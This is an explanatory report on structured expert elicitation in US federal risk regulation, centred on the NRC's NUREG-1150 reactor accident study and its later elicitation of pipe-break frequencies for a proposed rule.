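# Structured expert elicitation as evidence in federal regulatory risk analysis

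## What structured expert elicitation is and why regulators turn to it

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining specialists' judgments about an uncertain quantity as probabilities. An interviewer usually questions several specialists one at a time under a written protocol, and each states how likely the possible values are and why. U.S. federal agencies use the method when they must regulate a risk that nobody has measured well. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) traces the method to the decision theory of the 1950s. EPA began experimenting with it in the late 1970s, mainly to estimate harm from air pollution. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and nuclear waste facilities, began using it in the mid-1980s.

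The usual reason is that a decision is due and the data are missing. Kotra, Lee and colleagues (1996), in *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation*, NRC staff guidance for a proposed nuclear waste repository, listed four conditions that might justify the effort:

- the measurements are out of reach;
- the uncertainties are large and matter to the decision;
- more than one model fits the data;
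- someone has to judge whether a deliberately pessimistic assumption is pessimistic enough.

Some measurements are impractical. Drilling enough holes to map the rock around a repository might ruin the site, and a study of cancer in a human population can take twenty years or more. Kotra and colleagues warned, however, that elicitation is no substitute for data an applicant could reasonably collect. NRC staff kept that position in *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in November 2024 for technical areas that lack their own guidance.

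### Judgment with and without a procedure

Expert judgment is any informed opinion of a specialist, and no agency can work without it. Specialists decide which study design to use, which statistical test to run and which odd measurements to exclude. They make most of these decisions informally and keep little record of them. Two NRC programmes that rate the risk of events at reactors used to gather opinions informally when operating data ran short. *Simplified Expert Elicitation Procedure for Risk Assessment of Operating Events* offered their staff a short formal method instead.

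The EPA task force reserved the word elicitation for exercises with at least five elements. The problem must be unambiguous. A formal protocol must keep the interviews consistent and guard against known errors of judgment. Someone must identify and summarise the relevant evidence and share it with the experts. An interviewer, typically an independent one, must help each expert turn a belief into probabilities, a step called formal encoding. The output must be quantitative. A panel of eminent scientists who meet for a day and agree that a chemical "probably" causes cancer has exercised expert judgment, perhaps very well, but has not taken part in an elicitation. The task force offered the five elements as a minimum for using the name, and they do not guarantee quality.

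Structured elicitation requires numbers because experts who agree that an outcome is "likely" may have very different probabilities in mind. The task force cites an exercise in which the risk analyst Granger Morgan asked members of the executive committee of EPA's Science Advisory Board, the agency's outside scientific advisers, what probabilities they attached to "likely" and "not likely". The lowest probability that counted as "likely" differed among members by a factor of about ten thousand, and the ranges for the two terms overlapped.

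Elicitation also differs from peer review, though both use outside specialists. Peer reviewers assess the soundness of existing work, while experts in an elicitation supply part of the work and so cannot later review it. The task force also excluded value judgments from its definition. Experts may estimate how many deaths a pollutant causes, but officials decide how many are tolerable.

### The clairvoyance test

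The standard check on the first of the five elements is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who knew every fact about the past, present and future could answer it without asking what was meant.

The EPA task force illustrated the test with a homeowner who worries that children may be taking in lead from the garden and asks for the average concentration of lead in the surface soil "at my home". The clairvoyant cannot answer until the homeowner specifies what area "at my home" covers, how deep "surface" goes, and whether paved areas count. The homeowner excludes paved areas because the children will not dig beneath them. Most people would miss that the concentration by weight also changes from day to day as the soil gets wetter or drier. The homeowner settles on today's value, with the soil's present moisture included in its weight. The finished question asks for the current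 concentration of lead, in milligrams per kilogram, in the top two inches of soil within the legal boundaries of the property, excluding paved areas.

Unless the terms are defined precisely, two experts can give different numbers because they have answered different questions, and an analyst will mistake the gap for scientific disagreement. In an elicitation for EPA on lung damage from long-term exposure to ozone, the analysts defined mild lesions as those that could be detected only with an instrument such as an electron microscope, and moderate lesions as those visible to the naked eye.

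Good practice is to ask experts about quantities they have seen measured, because even a precise question can be a poor one if it falls outside their experience. For example, engineers often model the sideways spread of a pollution plume, σ, at a distance *x* from its source as σ(*x*) = *P* · *x*^*Q*, where *P* and *Q* are constants that depend on the weather. A question about *P* or *Q* is precise, but experts have never observed either, because the formula is a convenient description and not a law of physics. They have seen plumes measured at various distances, so they are better asked about the spread at those distances. The analysts must then work backwards to distributions for *P* and *Q*, and that problem may have several solutions or none.

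### An elicitation from start to finish

Kotra and colleagues mention a case that shows the whole sequence. The agency wants a probability distribution for the permeability of a whole layer of rock, that is, how easily water flows through it. It has data from only a few boreholes, the rock varies a great deal, and undiscovered fractures could carry most of the water.

The elicitation involves three kinds of expert. A generalist understands the wider project and how the final risk model will use the answer. A normative expert has training in probability, psychology and decision analysis, and knows how to question people about uncertainty. These two organise the exercise, and subject-matter experts, here hydrologists and geologists, provide the judgments the agency needs.

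The choice of subject-matter experts affects the result more than any later step. Kotra and colleagues asked for people with proven knowledge and diverse approaches who would disclose conflicts of interest and let the agency publish their names beside their judgments. They preferred disclosure and a balanced panel to barring experts with conflicts, since in a small field a bar might exclude nearly everyone who knows the subject. The EPA task force reports an informal survey of 38 elicitations, in which nearly 60 per cent used six to eight experts and almost 90 per cent used eleven or fewer. Panels are small partly because experts who trained in the same places and read the same papers add little to one another, so the benefit of each extra person falls quickly. Another reason is the Paperwork Reduction Act, under which an agency that questions more than nine outsiders generally has to seek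 clearance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

The organisers next refine the question with the experts and decide whether to split it. They might ask for the permeability of the layer directly, or ask separately about solid rock and fractures and combine the answers. The evidence that splitting produces better answers is mixed. Each expert receives the same briefing book, with papers from every technically respectable side of the dispute.

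Experts are trained before the interviews, mainly to reduce overconfidence, the tendency to state ranges that are too narrow. The EPA task force reproduces a summary of 21 studies in which people gave 98 per cent intervals for quantities whose true values the researchers knew. The true values should have fallen outside those intervals 2 per cent of the time, but they did so between 5 and 55 per cent of the time. Telling people about this record and urging them to widen their ranges helped only modestly. Detailed feedback on their own answers helped much more on yes-or-no questions, but only marginally more on continuous quantities such as permeability, and many of the quantities that regulators need are continuous.

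The other standard hazard is anchoring, in which people start from an available number and adjust too little. In one experiment, researchers asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from various causes. They told some participants that car accidents killed 50,000 and others that electrocution killed 1,000. The figure people received shifted their estimates for all the other causes. Experts can also anchor on their own best guess and set the extremes too close to it. Kotra and colleagues therefore advise questioning experts about the extremes of the distribution to reduce the influence of the central value.

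The interview takes place in private, often in the expert's own office, with the generalist and the normative expert both present. The interviewer might begin by asking for the 5th percentile, a permeability so low that the expert sees only a 5 per cent chance that the true value is below it. The 95th percentile is the matching high value, with a 5 per cent chance that the true value is above it, and the 50th percentile, or median, splits the probability in half. Suppose one hydrologist gives a 5th percentile of 1 millidarcy (a unit of permeability), a 95th of 200 and a median of 10. The span from 1 to 200 is then a 90 per cent interval, and if the hydrologist is well calibrated, nine in ten such intervals will contain the true value. Some interviewers use a probability wheel, a two-coloured disc with a spinner. The expert adjusts the coloured wedge until the spinner seems as likely to land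 on it as the event is to happen, and the interviewer reads the probability off the back. The interviewer also records the expert's reasoning so that a reviewer can later judge whether a number has any basis.

As soon as possible after answering, each expert sees a graph of the distribution that the answers imply and may revise it, giving a reason for every change. Some projects then hold a workshop where the experts compare judgments and reasons, followed by a second round of interviews, as the analysts did in the ozone study.

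Combining the experts' distributions into one, called aggregation, is optional and contentious. The simplest rule gives every expert equal weight and averages the probabilities. Another gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analysts already know. The decision theorists Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler reviewed the evidence and found that simple averages tend to perform quite well, but they can mislead. Suppose a second hydrologist believes that hidden fractures control the flow and gives 500, 2,000 and 10,000 as the three percentiles. The median of the averaged distribution then lies between 200 and 500, a range to which each hydrologist gives at most a 5 percent chance. The EPA task force advised against averaging when experts have such different views of how the world works, because their disagreement is the main result. A panel is also not a random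 sample of scientists, so the share of experts who hold a view does not measure the chance that the view is right.

Documentation is part of every step. Kotra and colleagues required the record to keep each expert's original judgment separate from any later processing by the analysts, such as smoothing or averaging, and they doubted that consensus alone could support a licence. Practitioners disagree about whether to attribute each judgment to a named expert. Some think accountability requires it, while others think experts will be franker if they need not defend an unpopular answer to their employers. An elicitation can take several years, and EPA's have cost between $200,000 and $2 million. *A survey of expert elicitation practices for probabilistic risk assessment* (Boring, 2015) likewise found that formal methods were often slow and expensive.

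### Where the numbers go

Elicited distributions seldom reach a decision on their own. They usually enter one of two kinds of analysis.

A probabilistic risk assessment is a model that breaks an accident into steps, gives each a probability and combines them. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building then fails one time in 10. Multiplying the three gives a release of radioactivity once in a million years. Operating records may supply the first two figures, but no one has a record of containment buildings failing under such conditions, so analysts use a probability distribution elicited from experts. If the experts put that last probability anywhere from one in 100 to one in 2, the final answer spans a factor of fifty. Real assessments contain thousands of such sequences, so analysts draw a value at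 random from each input distribution, compute the result and repeat the calculation many times to produce a distribution of results. The rules for judging these models are still developing. In August 2026 the NRC invited comment on its *Draft Interim Staff Guidance* (2026), which would tell its staff how to evaluate them.

A regulatory impact analysis is the cost and benefit study that accompanies a major federal rule. For an air pollution rule, analysts estimate how far emissions will fall, how much less pollution people will breathe, how many deaths that will prevent and what preventing them is worth in dollars. The elicited distribution usually enters at the third step, as the link between dose and death, and its spread carries through to the dollar benefits. The 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB's guidance for these studies, called for a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty in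 rules with annual effects of $1 billion or more and named experts as one source of the distributions.

In either analysis, an agency can use the experts' numbers in one of two ways. The first is to describe the uncertainty around an estimate that comes from data. Studies of a pollutant may give a best estimate of deaths with a statistical margin of error, but that margin covers only chance variation in the sample. It does not account for the possibility that the study measured the wrong thing or that its result does not hold at lower doses. Experts can widen or shift the range to reflect such doubts, and if the agency discarded their answers, the original estimate would still stand. The second is to provide the estimate itself when data do not, in which case an error by the experts becomes an error in the central number on which the agency relies.

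Most criticism concerns the second use. In its 2003 comments on OMB's draft rules, the American Bar Association argued that eliciting a probability distribution where the science is too uncertain to support one risks a "false sense of precision", and it wanted agencies to use such methods sparingly. The economist George Shackle had earlier made a deeper objection, that probabilities adding up to one presuppose a complete list of the possibilities, which experts on a poorly understood subject may not have. Defenders reply that an agency without data will rely on somebody's judgment anyway, and that a documented judgment can at least be challenged. This is a reason to prefer elicitation to an informal guess, but it does not show that the experts know anything about the quantity, and no protocol can supply knowledge that the field lacks. The EPA task force acknowledged this limit, describing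 elicitation as a way to characterise existing knowledge and holding that only investigative research can remove uncertainty.

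## Reactor accidents: the NRC's NUREG-1150 study

In the late 1980s the NRC used expert elicitation to estimate the risk of severe accidents, those that badly damage the reactor core, at five nuclear power plants. Surry, Sequoyah and Zion had pressurised water reactors, which keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Peach Bottom and Grand Gulf had boiling water reactors. The NRC published a first draft of the study in February 1987, a second in 1989, and the final version, *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150), in December 1990. Between the two drafts it discarded its first round of expert opinion and collected new judgments under a formal protocol.

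### Informal judgment and its critics

NUREG-1150 updated the NRC's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, the first complete probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. Engineers had believed that a severe accident would happen no more than about once in a million years of operation but could kill large numbers of people nearby. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated that core damage was much more likely than that and would do much less harm to the public. Records of the failures in the team's model were often sparse or missing, so the analysts filled the gaps with their own engineering judgment.

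In 1977 the NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review Rasmussen's study. The group endorsed the method with reservations. It thought the true risk might be higher or lower than the published figures and the stated uncertainty was probably too small. It also criticized the executive summary, which compared reactor accidents with hurricanes and meteorite strikes. The Commission then told its staff to avoid using the study or its methods in regulation. It changed this policy after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, which was of the type Rasmussen's team had ranked most probable. A later review committee under Herbert Kouts recounted this history in a report that Taylor (1990) sent to the commissioners in *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*.

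Later studies continued to use expert opinion informally. In *Methods for the elicitation and use of expert opinion in risk assessment*, written for the NRC, Mosleh, Bier and Apostolakis (1987) examined five areas of practice, including earthquake hazard and human error. They found that analysts had little help from elicitation specialists and that most relied on their own common sense. They judged that this was not always adequate, but they also saw evidence that expert opinion could work well in practice.

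The first draft of NUREG-1150, NRC's *Reactor risk reference document*, had the same weakness. NRC staff had asked specialists for opinions on the poorly understood parts of an accident, but without professional interviewers or a formal process. The weakness mattered more here because the staff also compared the estimated risks with the agency's safety goals and worked out the cost of plant changes that might reduce them. Three formal peer reviews followed in the United States. The most complete came from a panel under William Kastenberg of the University of California, Los Angeles. Panel members complained of a rushed schedule, missing assumptions and a "seriously flawed" process for polling experts.

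The study team accepted the criticism. In *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, they wrote that they had designed the new process to respond to the Lewis group and to an earlier committee chaired by Kouts in 1987. The principles behind the process, which Hora and Iman (1989) set out in *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis*, were to choose experts who disagree, train them to avoid known biases, document everything, and keep the uncertainty in the final answer.

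### The revised procedure

Sandia National Laboratories, which did most of the work, followed ten steps. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) describes them in its record of the panel on events inside the reactor vessel.

The team could not fully treat every uncertain input, so it began by choosing questions. It favoured issues that were uncertain and could change the estimated risk substantially. It also included some that it thought unimportant but that other engineers were arguing about, and some that the first draft had handled badly. The experts could add or drop issues. Five panels took on 31 questions about what happens after the core is damaged, such as how much pressure a containment building can stand. Another panel assessed the chance of core damage. The team's own staff acted as the experts for less important issues (*Analysis of core damage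 frequency from internal events*).

The team asked laboratories, utilities, reactor makers and consultants to nominate panel members. It wanted varied views and meant to exclude anyone with a stake in the findings. The nine-member In-Vessel panel nevertheless included employees of the NRC, Sandia, the utilities' research institute and Westinghouse, which designs pressurised water reactors. Harper and colleagues conceded that they could not meet every criterion for every expert and issue.

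In a half-day training session, Stephen Hora, a decision analyst at the University of Hawaii, taught the In-Vessel panel how to state beliefs as probability distributions. He also gave the members a 16-question quiz to complete overnight. Most members were overconfident. The team hoped they would correct for this once they knew, but it did not score the experts or adjust their answers.

Plant analysts then presented each issue and suggested a decomposition, a way to split it into simpler questions. They usually left out their own probabilities so that the experts would not anchor on them. The experts could change the decomposition or build their own, and they had two or three months to read and run calculations. They then met to debate the evidence, which often led them to revise their analyses. Afterward, each expert gave a private interview of about two hours.

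The team then averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights to preserve the full spread of opinion, and did not seek a best estimate. Where an expert had not considered a case, the analysts sometimes inserted the average of the other experts' answers, although they recognised that this narrowed the range. In their account, a more plausible level of risk was one that "a randomly chosen expert" would be more likely to accept. The EPA task force later warned against that reading.

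The analysts sent each written account back to its expert and, in a few cases, took silence as approval. They also recorded the discussions on video. The published volume lists the experts who answered each question but labels their answers A, B and C. These labels offer only weak anonymity, because some of the accounts cite the expert's own calculations or reports.

### One question in full: which breaks first, the pipe or the vessel?

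The In-Vessel panel's first question concerned a pressurised water reactor that has lost all means of cooling. The steam generators, which normally carry away the reactor's heat, have boiled dry, and no fresh water reaches the core. A relief valve holds the pressure near 2,500 pounds per square inch, about 170 times atmospheric pressure. The core melts, falls to the bottom of the steel vessel and eventually breaks through. At that pressure, the molten core could spray into the containment building and heat the air there quickly enough to threaten the walls.

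Before that happens, hot gas circulates through the hot leg, the large pipe from the vessel to a steam generator, and through the surge line, which connects the hot leg to the tank that controls the pressure. It would be better for the public if either pipe softened and burst first, because the pressure would drop and the melt would escape with much less force. An early break would also protect the thin tubes in the steam generators, whose rupture would give radioactive material a direct path outdoors.

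The analysts asked for the probability that such a break would occur before the vessel failed, and a distribution expressing the uncertainty about it. The three panel members who answered were William Camp of Sandia, Vernon Denny of Science Applications International Corporation and Robert Lutz of Westinghouse.

Expert A reduced the question to how hot the metal would get before the gas stopped circulating. He combined two sets of judgments:

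| Temperature of the hottest pipe | Probability that it peaks in this range | Probability that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Below 900 K | 10% | 0 |
| 900 to 1,000 K | 10% | rises from 0 to 50% |
| 1,000 to 1,200 K | 30% | rises from 50% to 100% |
| Above 1,200 K | 50% | 100% |

His answers, averaged over the temperatures, imply a 77 per cent chance that a pipe breaks first. He had guessed 67 to 75 per cent before working through the steps.

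Expert B estimated how long the vessel would last after the core lost its water (about two hours), how long each pipe would spend at 1,100 K in that period, and how long it could survive at that temperature. In the two-hour case, his median estimates were that the surge line would spend 20 minutes at 1,100 K but could survive only six. Across all the cases, he put the probability that a pipe would break at 65 per cent. He believed that the physics would either always break the pipe or never break it, so the 65 per cent was his confidence in "always", not the share of such accidents in which a pipe would break.

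Expert C asked how much of the zirconium around the fuel would react with steam, since the reaction gives off heat, and how long the vessel would hold after the core fell to the bottom. He defined seven combinations and gave median probabilities between 75 and 99 per cent, averaging roughly 87 per cent across his whole distribution.

The experts' overall probabilities agreed more closely than their reasoning did. Expert B expected the surge line to fail first every time, while Expert C expected the hot leg to. All three experts relied on computer models of accidents that nobody had observed. In the runs Expert C consulted for one plant, Seabrook, the hot leg's peak temperature ranged from 940 to 1,600 K, depending on how steam could move through the core and pipes. The pipe would probably survive at 940 K but would certainly fail at 1,600 K.

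The experts also answered in different formats because the question was not fully precise. "The probability" of a pipe break could mean either the share of accidents of this kind in which the pipe breaks or an expert's confidence about a single fixed fact, whether it would break in one exactly specified accident. Expert A gave a spread of probabilities, while Expert B gave odds on a yes-or-no proposition.

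When the analysts combined the three answers, the resulting distribution had two peaks. It put a 14 per cent probability on the pipe never breaking first and 44 per cent on its always breaking first, with the rest spread between. The median was 0.99, which fell in the upper peak and did not reflect the lower one. The mean works out at about 0.76.

The panel also considered an accident in which the seals of the main coolant pumps leak, so the pressure starts to fall early. Expert A saw a 50 per cent chance that the pipe could never break first in this case, Expert B put the probability of a break at 0.3 per cent, and Expert C put it at zero. Expert B based his figure on a single computer run by Expert A and said he would otherwise have gone higher. Expert A himself wanted more runs before he trusted the result. The three answers were therefore less independent than an equal-weight average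 implies.

### From the panel's answers to a risk estimate

The combined distribution became one input to an accident progression event tree, a model with roughly 100 branching questions for each plant. The analysts ran the model repeatedly, choosing the inputs by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each distribution into equally probable slices and draws from every slice. In a full blackout, the pipe always broke first in about 44 per cent of the runs and never broke first in about 14 per cent. In that 14 per cent, the vessel could fail at high pressure unless something else had lowered the pressure.

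Drawing values independently for each question can produce accidents that make no physical sense. When zirconium reacts with steam, it releases heat, which weakens the pipe, and hydrogen, which can later burn in the containment. Expert C warned that a run should not pair a cool core for one question with a hot core for the other. His answers had a correlation of 0.43 with the amount of zirconium that reacted. The analysts then mixed in Experts A and B with equal weight, which preserved the range of opinion, but the correlation fell to 0.06 because A and B had supplied no such link.

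The sampling also required shortcuts. It produced 13,895 different releases of radioactive material for Peach Bottom alone, which the analysts sorted into 54 groups before estimating the harm to people. They could run the detailed computer models of a release only ten or twenty times per plant, so they estimated the other releases with simple equations fitted to those runs.

For accidents that start with a fault inside the plant, the estimated frequencies of core damage were as follows.

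| Plant | Mean, per million reactor-years | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Surry | 40 | 6.8 to 130 |
| Sequoyah | 57 | 12 to 180 |
| Zion | 340 | 110 to 840 |
| Peach Bottom | 4.5 | 0.35 to 13 |
| Grand Gulf | 4.0 | 0.17 to 12 |

The 95th percentile for the chance of core damage is eight to seventy times the 5th. Only one of the seven expert panels worked on this estimate, so much of the spread comes from equipment records and estimates of human error. Expert judgment dominated the later stages, where the analysts estimated whether the containment would hold and how much radioactive material would escape.

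The later judgments substantially changed the risk estimates for the pressurised water reactors. The first draft attributed most of the risk to early failure of the containment, while the second attributed most of it to accidents in which radioactive material bypasses the containment through a connecting pipe or a ruptured steam generator tube. According to the Kouts committee, the estimates shifted because the analysts now thought it much more likely that the pressure would fall before the vessel broke, partly because of the hot leg. They also calculated lower pressures inside the containment and judged the building to be stronger. For a core damage accident at Surry, the new estimates were an 81 per cent chance that the containment would survive, a 12 per cent chance of a bypass and a 1 per cent chance of early failure.

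The risk estimate for Peach Bottom depended largely on the experts' answers to one question, whether molten debris would spread across the floor and melt through the steel shell of the containment. This kind of failure accounted for about 90 per cent of the estimated deaths. Some panel members thought the shell would almost always fail and others thought it would almost never fail, so the average depended mainly on how many of each the team had happened to recruit.

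### The reviewers' verdict

The nine members of the Kouts committee included Rasmussen, Kastenberg and George Apostolakis, a co-author of the 1987 critique. The committee preferred the formal process to the usual alternative, in which analysts make their own judgments and do not always record them, and it praised the training and documentation. But it considered elicitation less defensible than a validated computer model or an experiment, and it doubted that a different panel would reproduce the results.

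Its detailed complaints were about how the team had applied the method. The panels had too many analysts and too few people with practical engineering experience or experimental data of their own. Some members had to supply several thousand numbers. In places the team had asked for opinions where it could have done an analysis. Experts estimated, for example, that equipment would fail 70 to 80 per cent of the time above its rated temperature, but nobody had calculated how hot the equipment would become. The Sandia staff had also applied some answers beyond the original question. One panel had judged how a concrete containment would respond to pressure that built up over hours, and the staff, without consulting the panel again, extended its answers to pressure that rose within seconds.

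The committee was uneasy about the elicited leak rates for coolant pump seals, which had two widely separated peaks, because engineers could measure such leaks in a laboratory. On the hot leg, it complained that only one of the three experts had supplied a distribution and that it could not see how the team had combined the other two answers. Harper and colleagues reported in a volume published four months later that Expert C had in fact given distributions, and that the analysts had treated Expert B's 65 per cent as the share of runs in which the pipe always broke. This explained the calculation but did not resolve the committee's deeper worry that the evidence on pipe temperatures was weak.

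Equal weighting gave one expert a large influence on one set of the study's earthquake estimates, which came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The laboratory had asked five specialists to weight eight models of how shaking fades with distance. Four gave no weight to one of the models, and the fifth, who had devised it, gave it all of his. Averaging left that model with a weight of 20 per cent, and the committee named this as the main reason Livermore's hazard estimates were higher and more uncertain than a rival set from the Electric Power Research Institute. The medians of the two sets agreed fairly well at most sites, but the means did not. One expert's figure can largely determine the mean if it is ten times higher than everyone else's.

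The ranges also left out risks that the team did not model, including sabotage, accidents that begin while a reactor is shut down, and most cases in which operators misread the situation and take a harmful action. The committee thought such operator errors might add as much to the risk as some of the equipment failures in the model, and noted that bad decisions in the control room had contributed to both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The team also did not carry the uncertainty about health effects and the spread of fallout through to its final ranges. Harper and colleagues acknowledged that experts are sometimes wrong and that the true risk could lie outside the ranges.

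Even so, the Kouts committee and a committee of the American Nuclear Society urged the NRC to publish as soon as possible. Taylor, the agency's executive director for operations, promised three main changes, none of which involved a new round of elicitation. Staff would account for improvements at Zion, rewrite the chapters that drew general lessons, and add technical detail on important issues. The committee expected no one to repeat an exercise on this scale for several years because of its complexity and cost, but it thought elicitation on single issues could be practical.

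### What the NRC did with it, and what later work found

The study's clearest practical effect was at Zion. About 85 per cent of the estimated core damage frequency there came from one sequence, in which the plant loses a supply of cooling water and the seals of the coolant pumps then leak. The owner, Commonwealth Edison, agreed to make the water supply more reliable, fit better seals and improve its operating procedures. The study team estimated that these steps would bring Zion's core damage frequency close to that of the other pressurised water reactors. The company could act without knowing the exact frequency because this sequence contributed far more than any other.

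The NRC also continued to cite the study in its *Resolution of Generic Safety Issues*, a running record of safety problems common to many plants, and in 2012 NRC staff entered it as an exhibit in the licence renewal hearing for the Indian Point reactors. The study's elicitation procedure stayed in use longer than its numerical results. Kotra and colleagues listed the study among their precedents in 1996, and the agency later adapted the method to estimate how often reactor pipes break.

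Later research addressed several of the elicited questions. The NRC's 2012 State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses modelled accidents at Surry and Peach Bottom with newer computer codes. In the simulated Surry blackouts that operators failed to control, the hot leg broke before the vessel did. The panel had also thought this likely, with an average probability of about 76 per cent, and Expert C's judgment was closest to the result. This is a weak check because it compares newer calculations with judgments based on older ones, and no pressurised water reactor has had such an accident.

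Experiments in the 1990s gave firmer evidence on the spray of molten core into the containment. Researchers forced hot melt out of scale models of reactor vessels and measured the rise in pressure. The NRC concluded from these tests and related analysis that the spray was very unlikely to break large, strong containments such as those at Surry and Zion. The 1987 draft had been too pessimistic, and the second round of elicitation had moved in the right direction.

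The experts disagreed about whether Peach Bottom's steel shell would fail, but the answer depended on whether the containment floor was wet, which the panel had largely discounted. Analyses in the early 1990s found that a melt-through was very unlikely with water on the floor and almost certain without it. According to the Kouts committee, the experts' answers had hardly varied with the starting conditions. Each camp was therefore roughly right about one condition and wrong about the other, and the panel's average was not accurate for either.

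## Pipe breaks: an elicited frequency in a proposed reactor rule

In the early 2000s the NRC adapted the NUREG-1150 procedure to the narrower question of how often reactor cooling pipes break and how quickly that frequency falls as the break gets larger. It wanted the answer for a rule. A loss-of-coolant accident begins when water escapes from the reactor's cooling system faster than the normal supply can replace it. Section 50.46 of the NRC's regulations requires operators to show that emergency cooling could handle any such break, up to the complete severing of the largest pipe, which is about 30 inches across in most pressurised water reactors. Operators must also assume that the plant loses outside power at the same time and that the worst single equipment failure occurs.

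Engineers widely regard that break as extremely unlikely, yet the need to survive it can limit a plant's power output and determine how quickly its diesel generators must start. In March 2003 the commissioners told the staff to consider a smaller maximum break. The staff proposed a voluntary alternative, section 50.46a, that would keep the strict analysis for breaks up to a "transition break size" and relax it for larger ones. To choose that size, they needed to know how rare breaks of each size were.

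### Why there were no statistics to use

Reactors had suffered small leaks and ruptured steam generator tubes, but no medium or large break in the primary cooling system. NRC's *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008) reviews what analysts had tried in place of data on such breaks.

The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* relied mainly on failure records from oil and gas pipelines and estimated 30 large breaks per 100,000 reactor-years. Its analysts regarded the figure as pessimistic because they knew that reactor builders worked to stricter standards. In 1998 another NRC study started from leaks in reactor piping and multiplied their frequency by the chance that a leaking pipe would break. It set that chance at 2.5 divided by the pipe's diameter in millimetres, with a minimum of 1 per cent, so a leaking 100-millimetre pipe had a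 2.5 per cent chance of breaking. For pressurised water reactors this gave 0.36 large breaks per 100,000 reactor-years, about one-eightieth of the 1975 figure.

The 1998 formula came from work on fatigue cracks and did not account for pipes that burst without leaking first, as an 18-inch pipe at Surry did in 1986. It also put every break wider than six inches into one category, although the new rule had to distinguish a 7-inch break from a 30-inch one. Engineers could instead model crack growth from physical principles. In the 1980s such models gave a median frequency below one in a trillion a year for a direct break of the largest pipe at plants built by Combustion Engineering. But their inputs were heavily simplified, and no such break had ever happened, so nobody could check the estimates against real cases.

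### The panel and its questions

The staff tried out the exercise on NRC colleagues, then recruited twelve specialists from Westinghouse, the utility Exelon, two US national laboratories, the Swedish regulator, a German reactor safety institute and several consultancies. The training and private interviews followed the NUREG-1150 pattern, but this panel also met after the interviews to compare reasons and revise its answers.

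Few people can reliably tell a chance of one in ten million from one in a hundred million, so the team asked for ratios. It defined base cases, each a particular component under stated conditions, and a subgroup of the panel calculated how often each would fail. Every panelist chose a base case and judged how much more or less likely a break was elsewhere. If the base case was a pipe expected to break once in ten million years, a panelist might judge a second pipe five times as likely to break, with a 5 per cent chance that the true ratio is below 1 and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 50. The analysts converted these answers into frequencies and added them up to get a total for each panelist.

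The ratios made the task manageable, but they also anchored each estimate to a base case, so an error in a base case carried over to the estimates of everyone who used it. Many panelists chose the base cases that came from operating records.

The panel considered the gradual deterioration of pipes and vessels in normal operation. It left out earthquakes, dropped loads, stuck valves and deliberate violations of safety rules, and it assumed that future operation and oversight would resemble the past.

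The panelists had been overconfident on a training quiz of almanac facts, so the analysts widened the ranges of those who had given relatively narrow ones. Widening everyone's range could have raised the means and 95th percentiles by amounts the team thought it could not support, while leaving all the ranges alone would have lowered them modestly. The team kept the adjustment, although an outside reviewer commissioned by the NRC was sceptical of making any. In *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, Brothers (2005) argued that people who are overconfident about almanac facts may still be well calibrated in their own field, and that asking for ratios may itself reduce the problem.

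For pressurised water reactors, the panel's combined estimates were as follows, in breaks per million reactor-years.

| Break wider than | Median | Mean | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ inch | 3,900 | 7,300 | 690 to 23,000 |
| 1⅝ inches | 140 | 640 | 7.6 to 2,400 |
| 3 inches | 3.4 | 16 | 0.21 to 61 |
| 7 inches | 0.31 | 1.6 | 0.014 to 6.1 |
| 14 inches | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.00041 to 0.58 |
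| 31 inches | 0.0012 | 0.029 | 0.000035 to 0.081 |

The uncertainty grows with the size of the break. The 95th percentile is about 33 times the 5th for the smallest break category and about 2,300 times the 5th for the largest. These ranges reflect the panelists' uncertainty about their own estimates, averaged over the group. The panelists also disagreed with one another, and the confidence bounds for that disagreement spanned up to a factor of a thousand.

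Only the smallest category of breaks could be compared with operating experience. In boiling water reactors, small breaks had occurred 5.5 times per 10,000 reactor-years, and the panel's mean was 6.5. In pressurised water reactors, the panel's mean was twice the observed rate. Most of the observed events there were steam generator tube failures, for which the panel's estimate nearly matched the observed rate. For other small breaks, the panel's estimate was five times higher because it expected a recently discovered form of cracking to cause more failures. The agreement is little evidence that the panel's estimates for large breaks are accurate, because many panelists had started from the same operating records.

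### Arithmetic and geometric averages

If three experts put the frequency of a pipe break at 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year, the arithmetic mean, their sum divided by three, is about 3.4 in 1,000 a year. The geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is about 2 in 10,000. Calculating it is equivalent to averaging the exponents −5, −4 and −2. The arithmetic mean is about sixteen times the geometric mean. If a regulator relaxed a requirement for any break rarer than 1 in 1,000 a year, this break would qualify under the geometric mean but not under the arithmetic mean.

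The highest answer dominates the arithmetic mean, as it did with the Livermore earthquake estimates. If the first expert had said 1 in 10 million, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 5 in 100,000. High outliers affect the geometric mean less than the arithmetic mean, and low outliers affect it more. The geometric mean can never exceed the arithmetic mean, so it makes a hazard look less frequent whenever the experts disagree.

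An agency that thinks each expert equally likely to be right should expect breaks at the arithmetic mean rate, because a one-in-three chance that breaks are common adds far more to the expected number than a two-in-three chance that they are rare. The argument for the geometric mean is that, when answers differ by powers of ten, it lies nearer the middle of the panel and keeps one expert from setting the result. Both rules, as applied here, give every expert equal weight regardless of past accuracy.

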